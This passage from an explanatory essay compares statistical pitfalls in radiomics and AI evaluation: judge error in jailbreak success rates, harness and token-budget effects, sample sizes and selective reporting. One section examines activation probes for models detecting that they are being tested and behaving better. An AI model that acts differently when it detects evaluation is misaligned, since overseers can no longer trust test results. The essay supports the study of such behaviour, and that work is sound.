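Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these claims don't follow from the numbers. To be comparable, two rates must estimate the same kind of quantity. No medical researcher would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, but red-teaming papers do something similar. One study they examined reported 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. It had generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and judged the most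 promising one, while the rival method got a single response. If each response has just a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98.

The comparison therefore reveals little about which method is better.

The judge must also make the same kinds of error on both sides. On average,

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

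In an example from the paper, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured rates of harmful answers are still 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. A comparison can therefore be unfair even if the judge's overall accuracy is the same for every model.

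The same formula shows why low rates are especially hard to measure. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 3% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and about three in five flagged answers are harmless.

Real graders do differ in this way. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated graders to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The graders included LLM judges, safety classifiers and a simple search for refusal phrases. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. One of the researchers also graded every response by hand and found nearly equal rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3.

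Six of the eight graders also put the models within a point of each other. The other two ranked them in opposite orders. HarmBench's own classifier scored Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench difference came largely from what counts as harm, since the classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool's difference came largely from error. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human grader did not count, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

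All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of which were obvious failures. The other 112, on which the graders disagreed, included 39 of the 48 responses that the human grader had marked as successful attacks.

Large differences remained despite all this. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack method, and every grader scored it at least 58 points above the weaker one. Together with DeepSeek V3's consistent last place, this is good evidence that an automated judge can separate two models or methods that are far apart. But the judge's ratings cannot support a claim that a model gives harmful answers "2% of the time" unless somebody has compared them with human ratings of that model's answers. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave no definition at all.

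### Harnesses, tools and token budgets

Even when a test has an objective answer key, its scores depend on the prompt and harness. Yorke cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the prompt's format could move benchmark accuracy by tens of points. For agents, the harness also determines how much of its earlier work the model can still see. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer.

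The harness may not account for all 9.5 points, because scores also vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. A single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The problem is worse with few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed four fewer of 15 customer-service tasks after a change of harness, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed two more when rerun with nothing changed.

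In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of rerunning the tasks. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did the median harness change. Switching models changed 26%. On average across the seven models, no harness was better than another.

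Averages hid some real effects, though. On a larger set of tasks, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two when running the model Qwen3.8-27B. This was probably because the model often exceeded the response length limit, and Claude Code prompted it to continue while OpenCode did not. With a different model, on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses. A harness that suits one model can therefore handicap another, so using the same harness for every model does not guarantee a fair leaderboard.

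Medical tasks show a larger harness effect. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records, and repeated everything three times. They then divided the variation in scores among its sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 58% |
| Harness | 12% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 12% |
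| Repeated runs | 18% |

On the calculation and record-search tasks, the harnesses differed mainly in how often the model gave an answer. Where it answered in every harness, its scores were usually within 6 points of each other. The scores therefore partly reflect the model's ability to finish a task in a particular harness rather than its medical ability.

Scores can also change with the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that the evaluator allows per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, raising it from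 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though this was on only 12 problems and the gain varied a great deal between models. Scores on SWE-bench Pro and the medical benchmark HealthBench rose by only 0.3 points each.

Part of the gain came from extra attempts, because the models could submit answers repeatedly and a question counted as solved if any submission was right. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer cannot provide this feedback, so the higher figure reflects what a model can reach under favourable conditions rather than how often its answer is right.

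In a safety test, a small token budget can make a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was also about 60% higher with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

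The effect varies by model as well as by task. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested two models at low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from low to high, while GPT-5.4's score varied by no more than 3.7 points. GPT-5.4 stayed ahead at every setting, but a 23.6-point change could easily reorder a longer list of models.

### Reading "awareness of being tested" from inside a model

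A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. Some researchers have tried to find signs of this detection in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They collect activations for prompts explicitly labeled as evaluations and for prompts that look like ordinary use, then subtract one set's average from the other's to get a "direction". They check how well this direction separates a new set of test-like and ordinary prompts. The score is usually how far the AUC is from 0.5, measured at the model layer where that distance is largest.

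Researchers have used this score to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. One study found that the score rose with model size, and another found that it fell. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) offers an explanation. Noël wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and put the same task text inside each, which makes 36 pairs. The models were four versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

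Three of the pairs used the same announcement of an evaluation and differed only in the wording of the ordinary prompt, yet their correlations between score and model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative, and both published results lay within the range. With only four models per correlation, even random scores would often give both signs. But the results were not just noise from the choice of test items, because each pair gave a similar trend on separate halves of the items. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families.

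Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It extends the idea behind the ICC by splitting the unwanted variation among several sources. In this case a score depends on the model, the prompt pair and the test items, and also on combinations of them, since a prompt pair may favour one model over another. For k prompt pairs and n batches of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

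V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × prompt)/k + V(model × item)/n + V(rest)/(kn)],

where V stands for variance. A value of 1 means that the scores reflect only real differences between models, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.80. With one prompt pair, the usual practice, Noël got 0.018. The model itself accounted for 0.8% of all the variance in the scores.

Adding test items barely improves reliability. Suppose one prompt pair gives model A 0.30 and model B 0.20, while another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Ten thousand more items would make all four scores more precise, but the two pairs would still rank the models in opposite orders. Only averaging over many pairs can show which model scores higher in general. In the formula, a larger n shrinks the item term but not the model × prompt term. With V(model) set to 1, Noël's results imply that V(model × prompt) is about 47, so even with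 unlimited items the reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021. With unlimited prompt pairs and the original number of items, it would reach 0.54.

That is still short of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest, but in the Qwen2.5 data they differed much less. These estimates rest on four small models. In the other two families the reliability also fell well short of 0.80, though the values varied widely. In the medical benchmark, by contrast, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, which suggests that this is a weakness of one method and not of AI evaluation in general. Task completion can be measured much more directly than a faint internal signal.

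Noël also ran a negative control, a test on data from which the supposed signal has been removed. One of the published directions was the average difference in activations across 204 pairs of prompts. Noël reversed the signs of randomly chosen differences before averaging, which removed the information about evaluation but left the rest of the method unchanged. The resulting directions still scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. One reason is that the score takes the best of several dozen layers, so even a meaningless direction will do fairly well in at least one of them.

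The comparison covered four models. It used two prompt formats because the original code contained both without indicating which one had produced the published results. One model scored clearly above the meaningless directions only with the first format, and two others did so only with the second.

The prompts used for scoring were also flawed, because the "test" examples were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions while the "ordinary" examples were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.993. A direction that detected multiple-choice questions would therefore have scored high for awareness of being tested.

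Noël does not conclude that models are unaware of being tested, and one published finding held up fairly well. In a study of 15 models, the score rose with model size with a correlation of 0.60, which fell only to 0.56 after Noël corrected for picking the best layer. Noël could not repeat the random-sign control on those models, which had up to 70 billion parameters.

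## Too few patients and too few test items

Even with perfectly stable measurements, a study can give a wrong result because its patients or test items happen to be unusual. Statisticians call this sampling error. They calculate it in nearly the same way for a radiomics study and an AI benchmark, although small samples are a bigger problem in radiomics.

### The same margin of error in both fields

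The standard error of a result is roughly how much it would vary if researchers repeated the study with new samples of the same size. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose a radiomic signature scores an AUC of 0.75 in 50 patients with malignant lumps and 50 with benign ones. The usual formula, which James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982, is

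SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂),

where A is the AUC and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative patients. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positive patients both rank above one random negative patient. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the chance that one positive patient ranks above two negative ones. The formula needs these terms because each patient appears in 50 of the 2,500 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Here Q₁ is 0.600 and Q₂ is 0.643, which gives

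SE² = [0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804] / 2,500 = 0.0024.

The standard error is 0.049, and the interval is 0.75 ± 0.10, or 0.65 to 0.85.

Now suppose an AI model solves 60 of 100 test items. The binomial formula gives

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049,

so the interval is 60% ± 10 points, or 50% to 70%. The signature could be mediocre or quite good, and the model might solve half of all such items or more than two-thirds. Halving either interval takes four times as many patients or items.

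### Small samples and fitted models

A radiomics study also uses patients to choose features and set their weights, so sampling error affects the model itself. Suppose one feature has a true correlation of 0.30 with the outcome, and a second feature, uncorrelated with the first, has 0.25. In a sample of 100 patients, the weaker feature will look stronger about one time in three. With 1,000 patients, this happens about one time in nine. A real study has hundreds of candidate features, so two groups working on the same disease can easily publish signatures with no features in common, even if both did everything else correctly.

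Small samples also exaggerate effects when only significant results are published, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose many groups each test a signature whose true AUC is 0.60, using 50 positive and 50 negative patients. A result must exceed about 0.61 to be significantly better than chance. About 40% of the groups will exceed that threshold, and their average AUC will be about 0.65. If journals publish only those results, every published figure is too high, and the average advantage over chance is 0.15 instead of 0.10. With ten times as many patients, nearly every group would pass the threshold and the published average would be close to 0.60. Pozzi and colleagues count this among the main reasons that radiomics findings are fragile.

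### How many patients a signature needs

The traditional rule is at least ten events per predictor, where the events are the patients in the smaller outcome group. Halligan, Menu and Mallett (2021), in *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?*, give the example of a study of 100 breast cancer patients, 30 of whom respond to treatment, which should investigate three predictors. They contrast this with a published study that investigated 28 imaging biomarkers in 11 breast cancer patients, five of them non-responders.

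The statistician Richard Riley and colleagues have since proposed more exact criteria. A study that builds a model for a yes-or-no outcome needs enough patients to meet all three:

- **Little overfitting.** A model fitted to few patients gives its predictors too much weight. The weights should need shrinking by no more than 10% to suit new patients.
- **An honest estimate of fit.** R², a measure of how much of the outcome the model explains, should fall by no more than 0.05 after correction for overfitting.
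- **A precise average risk.** The study should estimate the overall share of patients with the outcome to within 5 percentage points.

The last criterion is the easiest to calculate. If half the patients have the outcome, the study needs

n = (1.96/0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 384 patients.

For overfitting, the formula is

n = p / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)],

where p is the number of candidate predictors, S is 0.9 for a 10% shrinkage, and R² is the version known as Cox–Snell. With 14 predictors and an R² of 0.3, the study needs 345 patients.

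*Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied these criteria to 116 radiomics studies that seven leading radiology journals published in 2023. Only 11 (9.5%) justified their sample size, and six of those had calculated it in advance. The median study built its model on 150 patients, with 14 predictors and 7.5 events per predictor. Only 12 studies had enough training patients to meet all three criteria, and the median shortfall was 268 patients. Even on the most lenient test, which counted all of a study's patients and applied only the criterion about average risk, 74 studies fell short. The old rule is a poor substitute for the three criteria, since 46 studies met it and only 12 met all three.

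The real shortfall is probably larger. Zhong and colleagues counted only the features in each final model, because most papers do not make clear how many were seriously considered. Riley's formula is meant to count every candidate feature. With 1,000 candidates and the same R² of 0.3, it would give a minimum of nearly 25,000 patients. That is too many, since radiomic features are often near-duplicates, but counting only the 14 selected features leaves out the others that were considered.

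Other medical prediction models have the same problem. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that 69 of 94 studies (73%) fell short of Riley's minimum sample size. It also found that the shortfall could not be detected from the AUC, which had a median of 0.84 in studies with enough patients and 0.83 in those without.

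The test sets are small too. Among the studies in the radiomics audit that tested on outside patients, the median number of those patients was 71. If half of them had the outcome, an AUC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11, so a signature could lose much of its accuracy in a new hospital without the test clearly showing it.

A benchmark of 150 items is a much less serious problem than a training set of 150 patients. In radiomics, a small training set makes the model worse and also makes it look better on the patients used to build it. An ordinary AI evaluation fits nothing to its test items, so a small benchmark gives an imprecise score that is as likely to be too low as too high, unless someone picked that score from several attempts.

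### Error bars for a single AI score

The usual starting point for AI evaluation is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. Some of the uncertainty in a score comes from which items the benchmark happens to contain, and the rest comes from the randomness in a model's answers. If a model answers each of n items K times, then

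SE² = [V(items) + V(answers)/K] / n,

where V(items) is the variance in the model's true success rate from item to item, and V(answers) is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. Suppose the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. V(items) is then 1/12 and V(answers) is 1/6. With 100 items, the interval is ±9.8 points for one answer per item, ±6.9 points for four, and never less than ±5.7 points however often the model repeats the test. An evaluator who treated four answers to 100 items as 400 separate items would report ±4.9 points, which is too narrow.

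Related test items cause a similar error. The reading benchmark DROP asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this instead of treating the questions as independent, the standard error on DROP was three times as large.

The cost of related items depends on the ICC, the same quantity that measures the stability of a radiomic feature. In this case it is the share of variation in the results that comes from differences between groups of items. If a benchmark has m items in each group, the variance of its score grows by a factor of

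1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on mathematics problems made from templates, where problems from the same template have similar wording but different details. The ICC for the small model's answers was 0.74. With ten variants of each template, this reduces the effective number of problems by a factor of 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. The 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

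In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, tasks from the same software project were only weakly correlated. The benchmark draws on 12 projects, and the median ICC across 129 AI systems was 0.034. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points, about what 26 random tasks would give.

The usual formula also fails on very small benchmarks. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The difference at 100 items is small and hardly matters for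 a score of 60%, but it matters more for rare outcomes. In one case in *CleanScore* (2026), the usual intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with 50 items and about 95% of the time with 200.

Many prominent benchmarks are this small because expert-level items are expensive to write. Bowyer and colleagues list AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions.

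### Which differences between models are real

Radiomics groups often test their signatures on different patients, but AI evaluators can easily give two models the same items. This makes comparisons much sharper. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 items and model B solves 50. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the difference is 10 points ± 14, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the evaluator compares the models item by item. They agree on 84 items, A alone solves 13, and B alone solves 3. The variance of the difference per item is

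V = (13 + 3)/100 − 0.10² = 0.15,

and the standard error is √(0.15/100) = 0.039. The difference is now 10 points ± 8, so A is probably better. The 84 items on which the models agree no longer add noise.

The same variance shows how many items a benchmark needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about

n = 7.85 × V / δ².

With V at 0.15, detecting a 10-point difference takes 118 items, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,300. For a similar case, Miller calculates 969 items for 3 points, but an error in the variance makes this too high. Miller's stated assumptions give about 730. Either way, a benchmark of 100 items cannot reliably separate models that are 3 points apart.

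The best current models are often that close. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the paired interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7, so the results did not establish which was better. They did show that both were better than the other five, and they separated the seven models into four tiers.

A larger benchmark is not always enough for the tasks developers care about. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each model answered 100 questions per subject under 100 versions of the prompt, giving 570,000 graded answers per model. The paper gives each model a range of plausible ranks. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and the worst is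 the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of eight models are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, its range is third to fifth.

When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as independent, the 15 models were clearly separated. When they treated the 57 subject areas as a sample of all possible subject areas, the ranks overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. The first analysis shows only which model did better on these particular questions, so anyone choosing a model for a new subject area needs the second.

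The ends of a ranking may be more certain than the middle. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used at most 22 prompts to rank eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Sarkar then randomly resampled the prompts 10,000 times, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and ranked the models again each time.

| Place in the original ranking | How often the model kept it |
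|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 68% each |
| 3rd to 6th | 27% to 48% |
| 7th | 86% |
| 8th | 99% |

The ranking therefore identified the worst model but left the best uncertain, and people mostly consult a leaderboard to find the best. The percentages are weak evidence about other leaderboards, because the task was specialised and the first-place model had results for only three prompts. Keeping an exact place is also a strict requirement, since a model that drops from third to fourth may still be well ahead of the eighth.

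The winner's curse applies to leaderboards too. If ten equally good models took a 100-item test and their scores varied by chance about as much as those of A and B above, the top score would be about 4 points above the average. The top model would probably lose that lead on a new set of items.

### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers have left these calculations out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

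The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on one narrow class of models, found that 15 of 27 papers gave confidence intervals or significance tests for their headline results. That is much better than 16%, but the sample is too small and specialised to establish a trend. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, still describes leaderboards without uncertainty estimates as typical, though it reports intervals for its own scores and marks the models that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often the reports that developers publish with new models include uncertainty estimates. In 2024 Miller called Meta's Llama 3 report a notable exception because it included simple intervals, but thought some were too narrow and others too wide.

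A missing confidence interval is easier to fix in AI evaluation than in radiomics. If the developer has saved the result for every item, anyone can calculate the interval later without new patients. Some AI evaluations are also already large enough to detect small differences. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 11 evaluations of models that developers had shrunk to run more cheaply, and ten could detect differences of 2 points or less.

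### When a safety test finds no failures

Safety tests often look for rare events, and the best possible result is that none occurred. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is

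p ≈ 3/n.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A developer whose model passes all of 400 attempts can therefore claim that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 130 requests of the kind tested. That may be good enough if a failure means a mildly rude answer, but it is not very reassuring if a failure means instructions that could help somebody make a weapon and millions of people use the model. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 attempts with no failures.

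Small safety tests leave even more uncertainty. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of whether models' advice loses sight of the user's goal, DeepSeek-V3 had no failures among 65 responses in each of three categories, but the upper bound on its failure rate in each category is 5.6%. That bound comes from the paper's 95% Wilson interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends. The 3/n rule puts the whole 5% on the upper end and gives 4.6%.

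The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing AI systems, warns that test cases generated from the same template may not be. If 300 attempts came from 30 templates, with ten variants of each and an ICC as high as in Qiu's mathematics problems, they would be equivalent to about 39 independent attempts, and the bound would rise from 1% to nearly 8%. The bound also doesn't apply to situations that the test never included, however many attempts are made.

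The bound also doesn't account for failures the judge misses. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles. One of Zhang's judge prompts flagged no harmful answers from MiniMax M2, which would give an upper bound of 0.75%, but another flagged 4.2% of the same answers.

Unlike radiomics researchers, who can't afford to study 30,000 patients, AI evaluators can afford to run 30,000 attempts. But it is hard to write requests that differ meaningfully from one another. Running the same 400 requests 75 times each also produces 30,000 attempts, but it mostly shows how the model handles those 400.

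## Many possible analyses, with only the best one reported

Formulas for sampling error assume that a research group runs one analysis and reports it. But a radiomics group can analyse the same scans in hundreds of ways, and an AI developer can rerun a benchmark with different settings until the score looks good. Statisticians use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for defensible choices that a researcher can make after seeing the data and that can change the result. These choices can distort findings even when nobody cheats, because someone who tries three reasonable settings and keeps the one that gave the best result may sincerely believe it was the right one.

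### Thirty-eight tests on 44 patients

A test with the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of declaring a useless feature significant. If a group tests k useless features and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

For 38 features, this is 1 − 0.95³⁸ = 0.86.

*False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features* (Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden, 2015) reviewed 15 early studies, from 2009 to 2013, that looked for links between texture features in CT or PET scans and cancer patients' outcomes. PET scans show where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The studies had an average of 44 patients and 38 tests. The number of tests ranged from 8 to 102, so the chance of at least one false positive ranged from 34% to 99%. Chalkidou and colleagues put the average chance at 76%, although the counts they list give about 72%.

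The 76% is the chance that a study would find at least one significant feature if none of its features were related to the outcome. It differs from the chance that a published finding was false, which also depends on how many features really do predict outcomes. The 76% also assumes that the features are independent, which is pessimistic because texture features tend to correlate with one another and with tumour volume. If 38 features carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the chance would be 40%.

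Nine of the 15 studies also searched for the best cut-off. A texture feature is a continuous number, so researchers who want a high-risk and a low-risk group must decide where to divide the patients. These researchers tried many dividing points and kept the one that separated the outcomes best. Douglas Altman and colleagues had published a correction for this in 1994. If p is the smallest p-value found, and the search leaves out the top and bottom tenth of the feature's values, the corrected value is

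−1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 ln p).

For p = 0.01, ln p is −4.605 and the term in brackets is −9.82, so the corrected value is 0.16, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. For the corrected value to reach 0.05, the p-value at the best cut-off must be about 0.0023.

Chalkidou and colleagues applied this correction where a study had searched for a cut-off, then used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to account for the number of features. This procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. With 38 tests, the first threshold is 0.0013. Of the twelve studies that had done no validation, nine gave enough information for the correction and had not already made one. None of the nine had a significant result after correction.

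The other three studies had some form of validation. Two claimed no link between texture and outcome. The third claimed that a feature called entropy, with a cut-off of 1.233, was linked to outcome. An earlier study of the same training patients had chosen a different feature, uniformity, with a cut-off of 0.624, so the later study didn't test the earlier finding.

No two of the 15 studies matched in both feature and cut-off. High uniformity was associated with a good prognosis in a study of oesophageal cancer but a poor one in a study of colorectal cancer. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that texture measures the mix of cell populations in a tumour, because a more mixed tumour should be more dangerous in either organ. Chalkidou and colleagues acknowledge that texture may reflect some other property, which could behave differently between cancers.

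### Random numbers that predicted survival

Chalkidou and colleagues also took the survival data of 21 oesophageal cancer patients from one of the 15 studies and replaced the texture features with 100 sets of random numbers. For each set, they followed the usual method of looking for the best cut-off and comparing the survival of patients above and below it.

Ten of the 100 random variables "predicted" survival. The best had an AUC of 0.796, higher than the AUCs of real texture features in six of the published studies. Patients below its cut-off lived an average of 20.7 months and patients above it 14.6 months (p = 0.020). When the researchers divided the patients at the variable's mean instead, the p-value rose to 0.178.

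Ten is fewer than Altman's formula predicts. The formula turns a p-value of 0.05 into 0.49, so nearly half of all useless variables should pass if the researcher always finds the smallest p-value. The software may have chosen the cut-off that best separated survivors from non-survivors, which isn't necessarily the one with the smallest p-value, and 21 patients allow few possible cut-offs. If the published studies worked the same way, the correction was too strict for them. Their findings still wouldn't be credible, though, because with a 10% false-positive rate per feature, 38 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 98% of the time.

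### 288 versions of one dataset

Modern radiomics studies often have more patients, but they also involve many more analysis choices, most of which never appear as separate tests. Namdar et al. (2025), in *Open-radiomics*, measured the effect of four such choices. They used public MRI scans of 369 people with brain tumours called gliomas, 293 high-grade and 76 low-grade, and trained models to tell the two grades apart. They varied the type of MRI image (four options), the part of the tumour (four), the method of normalising brightness (six) and the bin width (three), which made 288 versions of one dataset. For each version, they randomly divided the patients into training and test groups 100 times, giving 28,800 test results.

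The average AUC was 0.891. The best version averaged 0.956, with a standard deviation of 0.033 across its results. In 140 of the 288 versions, the highest-scoring split gave an AUC above 0.99, and 28 of the 28,800 results were a perfect 1.00. A research team that ran one of those 28 analyses could publish a perfect AUC without doing anything improper. Each test group had only about 74 patients, about 15 of them with low-grade tumours.

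The four choices did not matter equally. Average AUC ranged from 0.864 to 0.931 across types of MRI image, but only from 0.890 to 0.892 across bin widths. Bin width can reorder patients on a texture feature, but Namdar et al. trained a new model for every version, so the model could adapt to the new values, unlike a published signature with fixed weights.

This exercise is close to what statisticians call a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the whole spread of results. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on one combination of settings. This finding didn't, because high-grade and low-grade gliomas usually look different and even the average version separated them well. Picking the best result exaggerated a real effect, but if the effect had been weaker, the same amount of exaggeration could have made a worthless signature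 look promising.

A multiverse can't show which version is correct, and its average means little if most of the versions are poor. The number of versions also grows quickly. Five feature-selection methods and five types of classifier would turn the 288 versions into 7,200. Pozzi and colleagues point out that in studies tracking how features change between scans, the number also multiplies with the time-points and the ways of measuring change.

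### One negative study in 149

Journals then select among the results that researchers submit. Kocak, Bulut and colleagues (2023), in *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)*, took a random sample of 149 radiomics papers from leading clinical radiology journals and found only one that reported a negative result for radiomics. Of the 149 papers, 44% did not compare radiomics with a non-radiomic method, so they could not have shown that a simpler method performed better. Reviews of single topics show a similar pattern. For example, *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas* covers 27 studies, 26 of them positive.

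This record is implausibly good. Even if all 149 signatures worked, and every study had a 95% chance of showing it, about seven studies should have come out negative by chance.

However, most positive papers can be true even when negative ones are scarce. Suppose 1,000 groups each test a signature, and 300 of the signatures work. If a working signature tests positive 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time, there will be 240 true positives and 35 false ones. Even if journals rejected every negative paper, 87% of the published findings would be true. Now suppose flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 50%. There are still 240 true positives, but 350 false ones, so only 41% of the published findings are true. All the published papers are positive in both cases, so a reader cannot tell the cases apart by counting negative papers.

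Statistical tests for publication bias are also inconclusive. They usually check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which would happen if small studies were published only when they got a lucky result. *CT and MRI radiomics in cardiovascular risk prediction* found this pattern (p = 0.017), while *MRI-based radiomics for noninvasive prediction of GPC3 expression in hepatocellular carcinoma*, on liver cancer, did not (p = 0.38). In the glioma review, most of the tests were not significant, but one was significant among the better studies with separate validation data. These tests easily miss bias when there are few studies, or when all the studies are small and overstate their effects equally.

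Models can also perform poorly even when a test finds no evidence of publication bias. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction*, a review of attempts to predict a genetic marker in brain tumours, found no such evidence but concluded that the models were not accurate.

### The same choices in AI evaluation

AI developers can choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two equally good models take ten benchmarks, with independent results and no ties. Each model has about a 95% chance of leading on at least three, so each developer can nearly always show a chart with three wins.

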